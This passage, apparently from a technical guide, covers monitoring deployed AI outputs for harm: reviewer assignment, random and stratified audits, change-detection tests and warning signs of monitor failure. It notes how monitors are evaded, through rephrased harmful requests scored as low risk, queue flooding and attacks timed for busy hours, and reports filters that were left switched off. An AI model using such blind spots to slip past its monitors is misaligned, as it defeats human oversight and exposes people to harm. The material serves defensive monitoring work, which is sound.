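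In one of the six scenarios, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. A false alarm there cost about a ninetieth as much as a missed fraud, and the model of the analysts couldn't reliably predict which of them would be right. With the same costs but more alerts, DeCCaF did better than random. In monitoring for very serious harm, a miss may also be far worse than a false alarm, so an operator should check the predictions about reviewers before using them to assign work. The simulated analysts also never got tired or changed how they worked.

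### Learning reviewers' abilities during operation

DeCCaF learns from past decisions, but reviewers gain experience and new kinds of harm appear. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study a system that keeps learning while it assigns tasks. Each person or AI model has a fixed share of the tasks over the long run. They prove that the best rule gives a task to whoever has the highest value of

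chance of being right − price of that reviewer's time

The system puts a larger penalty on the time of reviewers it would otherwise overuse. In the example with Ana and Ben, if Ana's time carries any penalty between 5 and 40 percentage points and Ben's carries no penalty, the system gives the code to Ben and the chemistry answer to Ana.

The right penalty for each reviewer isn't known in advance, so the system keeps a running count for each one. The count rises when a reviewer gets more than their share of tasks and falls when they get less, but never drops below zero. The system multiplies the count by a constant and subtracts the result from the reviewer's score. Suppose Ana's share is 25%. Each task she receives raises her count by 0.75, and each task that goes to someone else lowers it by 0.25. With the constant at 0.5, as in the main experiments, one task temporarily lowers her score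 by 37.5 percentage points. A smaller constant allows better matches but lets her workload drift further from its target.

After each task, the system updates its estimate of the ability of whoever handled it. Everyone with a positive share keeps receiving tasks, so the system keeps collecting data on the whole team. In the experiments, always assigning tasks by the current best estimates worked about as well as adding deliberate exploration. Both approaches led to fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares, on tasks that included medical images, bank data and exam questions. Assigning tasks in batches of 100 reduced errors slightly further, but tasks then had to wait for a batch to fill.

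Most of these tests used AI models in place of people, and they all assumed that the true answer arrives immediately after each decision, but a monitor's operator often never learns it. Setting a reviewer's long-run share of the work also doesn't prevent overload in a single hour, so the system still needs hourly limits. Anthropic's results also suggest estimating each reviewer's ability separately for the start and end of a session. If a reviewer's catch rate falls after 50 decisions, the system could send the next difficult output to someone who has just come on duty.

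Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each reviewer randomly selected cases. Otherwise, a skilled reviewer who gets the hardest outputs may look worse than a colleague who gets easy ones. When monitoring AI outputs, the operator should plant some of these cases, to know the right answers and have enough harmful examples. Reliably telling a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful cases from one who catches 90% takes about 200 such cases each. A small team should therefore start by measuring reviewers on a few broad kinds of output, not on every task.

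## Auditing released outputs and noticing failure

Planted test cases show how well reviewers handle the outputs they see, but they don't cover the 98,000 outputs a day that the service in the running example releases without review. When the fast score gets worse at detecting harm, the service's records can look better. Suppose people find a new way to phrase harmful requests, and 25 of band A's 100 harmful outputs now score in band D. Deferrals fall from 2,000 to 1,975 a day, and reviewers block 100 harmful outputs instead of 120. The miss rate has risen from 40% to 50%, but the service seems to produce less harm because the queue is shorter and reviewers block fewer outputs.

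Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that, under selective feedback, records alone can't establish the current risk. Today's released outputs have no labels yet, so the operator's records are consistent with all of them being harmless and with all of them being harmful. Ruling out either possibility requires an assumption about how fast risk can change.

The direct remedy is to review a random sample of released outputs. The sample represents everything the service released, including the kinds of harm that the fast score ranks too low.

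### What random audits find

Even if reviewers spend all 400 of their spare daily reviews on random releases, the sample will contain a harmful output only about once every five days, so a day with none is weak evidence that few harmful outputs were released. When a random sample of n outputs contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful share is about 3/n. For 400 audits that is 0.75%, or 735 harmful releases a day, almost 15 times the true number. After 30 days, a typical sample of 12,000 would contain six harmful outputs, which is still compatible with anything from 18 to 107 harmful releases a day.

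Auditing only band C would find 1.5 harmful outputs a day. These would help retrain the fast score but provide no information about band D, where the new attacks went. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine, but recommends choosing some cases at random or by stratified sampling so that trends are meaningful.

### Sampling the bands at different rates

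Stratified sampling lets the operator audit band C more heavily without ignoring band D. Each harmful output found counts for the number of outputs it represents:

estimated harmful releases = (8,000 ÷ audits in C) × harmful found in C + (90,000 ÷ audits in D) × harmful found in D

With 200 audits in each band, a harmful output found in band C counts as 40 harmful outputs in the estimate, and one found in band D counts as 450. The estimate is unbiased as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. The sampling rates affect how much the estimate varies. The table assumes that auditors recognise every harmful output they review.

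| Daily audits in band C | Daily audits in band D | Harmful outputs in a month's sample | Standard deviation of the monthly estimate (true value: 50 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 367 | 6 | 20 |
| 107 | 293 | 14 | 17 |
| 200 | 200 | 24 | 18 |
| 390 | 10 | 44 | 78 |

The first row samples both bands at the same rate. The second is the most accurate. It samples each band in proportion to the square root of the band's harmful share, which is the best rate when harm is rare and the system releases everything in these bands. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives the general form of this rule. Harm is about 17 times as common in band C as in band D, so the operator should sample band C at about four times the rate of band D. An equal split is nearly as accurate and provides more examples of harm to learn from, so it is a sensible starting point.

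The last row shows the danger of trusting the fast score too much. In about 93% of months, the audits would find nothing in band D and the estimate would be around 30 harmful releases a day. In the other months, a single harmful release found in band D would add 300 a day to the estimate. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing score-based sampling with uniform sampling. Averaging the last row's rates with the first row's would cut the estimate's standard deviation from 78 to 19.

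The operator doesn't know the harmful shares in advance, and measuring them takes labels. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) therefore give each group its proportional share of the audits, but pick riskier items more often within each group. For an image classifier that was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. The gain was much smaller for a credit default model, equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many random labels.

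*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because a person supplies the label. In a Pinterest simulation, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that a badly degraded score widened the confidence interval by 63% but left the estimate practically unbiased (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

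### Using a language model to audit more outputs

Pinterest samples posts daily, in proportion to their views and risk scores, and has a language model label them. With 50,000 labels a day, it can detect a 6% week-to-week change in one category of violating content. The running example has only 400 audits a day, so unreviewed harm would have to roughly quadruple before a comparison of two weeks reliably showed a change.

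When harm is rare, a language model auditing releases can produce more false positives than correct flags, as with calibration labels, so people should check everything it flags. In the running example, if the model audited 50,000 random releases a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would produce about 50 false flags and up to 25 correct ones. Checking them all would take less than a fifth of the team's spare reviews. People would still need to read some unflagged outputs, because the model may miss the same harm as the fast score.

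### Estimating the whole miss rate

Audits of released outputs measure only the harmful outputs that never went to review. To estimate the overall miss rate, the operator also needs to know what share of planted harmful cases reviewers catch. If reviewers block 120 harmful outputs a day and catch 80% of planted ones, they probably saw 150 and let 30 through. If audits suggest another 50 went out unreviewed, the service missed 80 of 200, or 40%, ignoring time-outs.

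The audit count needs the same correction, because auditors overlook harm too. After a month at the most accurate sampling rates, the 95% range for unreviewed harm would be roughly 13 to 87 outputs a day, for a miss rate of 26% to 49%. Auditors may catch less than 80% of harmful outputs, since harm is even rarer in released outputs than in the review queue. The operator should therefore plant test cases among the audits as well.

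### Fitting audits around the review queue

Audits and deferred outputs need the same reviewers. Putting just 200 audits a day in the ordinary queue would raise the share of deferrals that miss the 10-minute deadline from 4% to 20%, and the miss rate from 42% to 52%. As with other work that has no deadline, reviewers should therefore audit only when no deferred output is waiting, and put the audit aside when one arrives.

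As it releases each output, the system should still decide whether to select it for audit. If reviewers instead picked from recent releases whenever they had time, they would mostly sample quiet hours and miss an attack timed for a busy one. Interrupted audits should go back on the list, or the sample will lose the long outputs that reviewers are least likely to finish.

Deng describes a similar trade-off in fraud detection, where too few audits delay the evidence needed to justify automatic decisions and too many overload the analysts. Deng also adds an allowance for the age of the labels. Suppose a month of audits shows that at most 0.099% of releases are harmful, the average label is 15 days old, and the operator assumes that risk can rise by 0.001 percentage points a day. The upper bound for today is then 0.114%, which would fail a 0.1% target. Deng sends cases without enough evidence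 back to analysts. In the running example, five reviewers can't check 98,000 outputs, so the service would have to restrict what it releases.

### Detecting change without constant false alarms

If an operator runs a daily test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. The operator needs a test that stays valid however often someone looks at the results.

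One such test keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Suppose the operator audits 400 randomly chosen releases a day to learn whether harmful releases have risen from 50 a day to 200. Each harmful output found multiplies the score by 4, because finding one is four times as likely after the rise. Each harmless output multiplies it by 0.9985, so a day with no harmful outputs found cuts the score by nearly half. The operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If harmful releases haven't risen, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. If they rose on the first day, the alarm would come after about a week on average.

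However, the score keeps shrinking while harm stays at its usual rate. If harm rose after six months, the alarm would take about four more months to go off. To shorten this delay, the operator can divide the starting score into 365 equal parts, start betting with one part each day, and use the total as the score. The chance of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5%, and the test would detect a rise that began on most days of the year in under three weeks.

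Auditing fewer outputs mainly delays detection. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) finds the same for a related test. In the example, detecting a failure would take about twice as long with 200 audits a day as with 400.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm when a lower limit on the average loss since deployment exceeds, by more than a chosen tolerance, an upper limit on the loss measured before deployment. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add labels from another model and use a few human labels to correct that model's bias. They tested this on a language model answering questions, with one human label and 15 model labels at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average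 error passed the allowed level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 using human labels alone. When GPT-4.1 supplied the model labels, the alarm came at about step 450.

The delay was long even though wrong answers are far more common than harmful outputs in most monitoring, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. An average harm rate calculated since deployment also reacts slowly when a system has been running for a long time. If the daily rate of harm doubled after 300 days, the average would take another 34 days to rise by 10%.

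A change in the labeller may also cause an alarm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that automated judges drift when the underlying model changes or starts to interpret the instructions differently. Pinterest therefore labels the same sample again after an alarm and sends the most influential positives to experts before concluding that harm has increased.

### Complaints and incidents

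Complaints can reveal a rare, serious failure long before a random sample would. But people don't report every failure, and someone who asked for malware has no reason to report receiving it. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the actual prevalence of violating content.

Complaints would distort the audit estimate if the operator mixed them into the random sample. Adding ten harmful outputs from complaints to one day's 400 audits would raise that day's estimate by about 2,400 harmful outputs. The operator should count each confirmed complaint once and use the random sample to estimate harm among the remaining releases.

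Anthropic had a failure that its monitor could not have revealed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, for 11 months a setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters and their logging for contractors. Anthropic later had a language model scan the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from the company's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate incident, an outside tip revealed that contractors had gained access to models they weren't supposed to use.

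Audits should draw from a record of everything the system released, kept separate from the monitor's log. An incident can also prompt a search for similar cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination. Such searches can cover far more outputs than random audits, but they are designed to find a known kind of failure.

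### Warning signs

The table links each sign to the term of the miss-rate formula it is most likely to affect: d (harm sent for review), q (harm that times out) or s (the reviewers' catch rate).

| Sign | Likely failure | Term | First correction to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate rises | Traffic or scores have changed, or someone is flooding the queue | q | Limit deferrals per user and raise the threshold until the queue recovers |
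| More deferrals time out | Too few reviewers in busy hours | q | Stop deferring the lowest-value outputs in those hours |
| Reviewers reject fewer outputs | Reviewers miss more, or harmful outputs get lower scores | s or d | Plant known harmful cases to find out which |
| Reviews get shorter | Reviewers are rushing | s | Reduce the load per reviewer and shorten sessions |
| Flag rate is stable but audits find more harm | The fast score misses a new kind of harm | d | Defer outputs like those found, then retrain the score |
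| The system scores fewer outputs than it releases | Some traffic bypasses the monitor | d | Hold unscored outputs until scoring works again |

An operator who checks only completed reviews can miss a growing number of time-outs, because the reviews that finish may still be good. In a simulation of audits under heavy load, *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) found that the share of cases reviewed collapsed while the quality of the completed reviews barely changed.

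Shorter reviews are a reason for concern, although they may simply mean that reviewers have gained experience. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

A fall in rejections is the hardest sign to interpret. Suppose reviewers in the running example start blocking 90 outputs a day instead of 120. Their catch rate may have fallen from 80% to 60%, or the share of harm sent to them may have fallen from 75% to 56%. Either change would raise the miss rate from 40% to 55%. Or the service may be producing a quarter less harm, which would leave the miss rate at 40%. Ten planted cases a day would probably reveal a drop in catch rate within about a week. Telling the other two explanations apart would take two to three months at 400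 audits a day.
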